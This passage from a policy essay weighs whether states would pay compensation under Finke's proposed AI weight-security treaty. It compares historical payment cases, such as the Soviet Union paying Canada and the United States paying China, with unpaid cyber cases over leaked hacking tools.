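Finke may underestimate material pressure in expecting great powers to face only minor material consequences for a violation. In 2015 China negotiated after the United States had prepared sanctions, and chip controls now give the United States and its partners another way to apply pressure. Finke recognises that reputation would matter more if states with and without advanced AI still gained from trading with each other, but is unsure whether they would. A host state that depended on imported chips would probably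 care more about its suppliers' opinion than about its general standing.

Reputation might matter more under an AI treaty than it did in these cases. Nobody could show that the United States had promised to keep its hacking tools safe, so it broke no promise by losing them. A government that signed a treaty on weight security and then ignored an audit would be in a more awkward position. Even so, Finke would allow withdrawal on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances, which could give a government concerned about its reputation a respectable way to leave.

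### What the paid cases had in common

In both cases that ended in payment, everyone knew who had caused the damage, which was physical and happened on a single occasion. Each dispute was between two governments, which could settle it without persuading anyone else. Each claim also had a fairly clear rule behind it. The Soviet and American governments paid sums that were small for them, and both could pay without admitting legal liability.

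The Chernobyl disaster also had an obvious source and caused physical damage, but there were many potential claimants, the possible bill was enormous and no applicable treaty imposed liability. Knowing who caused the harm was evidently not enough to secure a remedy.

In the cyber cases, the accused governments denied responsibility, and proving their responsibility would often have meant exposing intelligence sources. The accusers also spied on others and had little interest in a broad rule they might break themselves. Sanctions were easier because the United States could impose them under its own law, without going to a tribunal or saying which international rule the attackers had broken. Governments sanctioned the attackers, but none sanctioned the state that had lost the tools.

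Major powers have sometimes paid weaker states, so the effect of power seems less simple than one might expect. The Soviet Union paid Canada, which was far weaker, and the United States paid China when China was much weaker than it is today. Neither payment required the payer to change how it guarded its secrets. A great power may find it easier to pay a modest sum than to let foreigners influence its security agencies or leading companies.

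Seven cases are too few to establish which of these features matters most, especially since most of them occur together. Other disputes also complicate the pattern. In 2001 an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter, whose pilot died, and made an emergency landing in China. China asked for about $1 million in costs and refused the $34,567 that the United States offered. The dispute involved only two governments and a small sum, and the facts of the landing were plain, but the governments disagreed about who had caused the collision.

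All the cyber cases are also more recent than the two payments, so it is hard to separate the effect of the technology from that of changing relations between the major powers. Russia's 2019 settlement over the Arctic Sunrise suggests that major powers have not stopped paying altogether, though it came after an arbitration award. The cases also include only those that became public. A government that lost something dangerous could compensate an ally quietly, perhaps with intelligence or technical help, and neither would have much reason to announce it.

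The hypothetical leak has more in common with the unpaid cases. The host state could dispute which model the attackers had used, and $180 million is nearly three times what the United States agreed to pay over Belgrade, adjusted for inflation. But the injured state would have an auditor's written warning, which is better evidence of carelessness than Canada had about the satellite. If a treaty had also made it a breach to ignore that warning, the claim would look more like Canada's, although a dispute over causation would weaken the resemblance.
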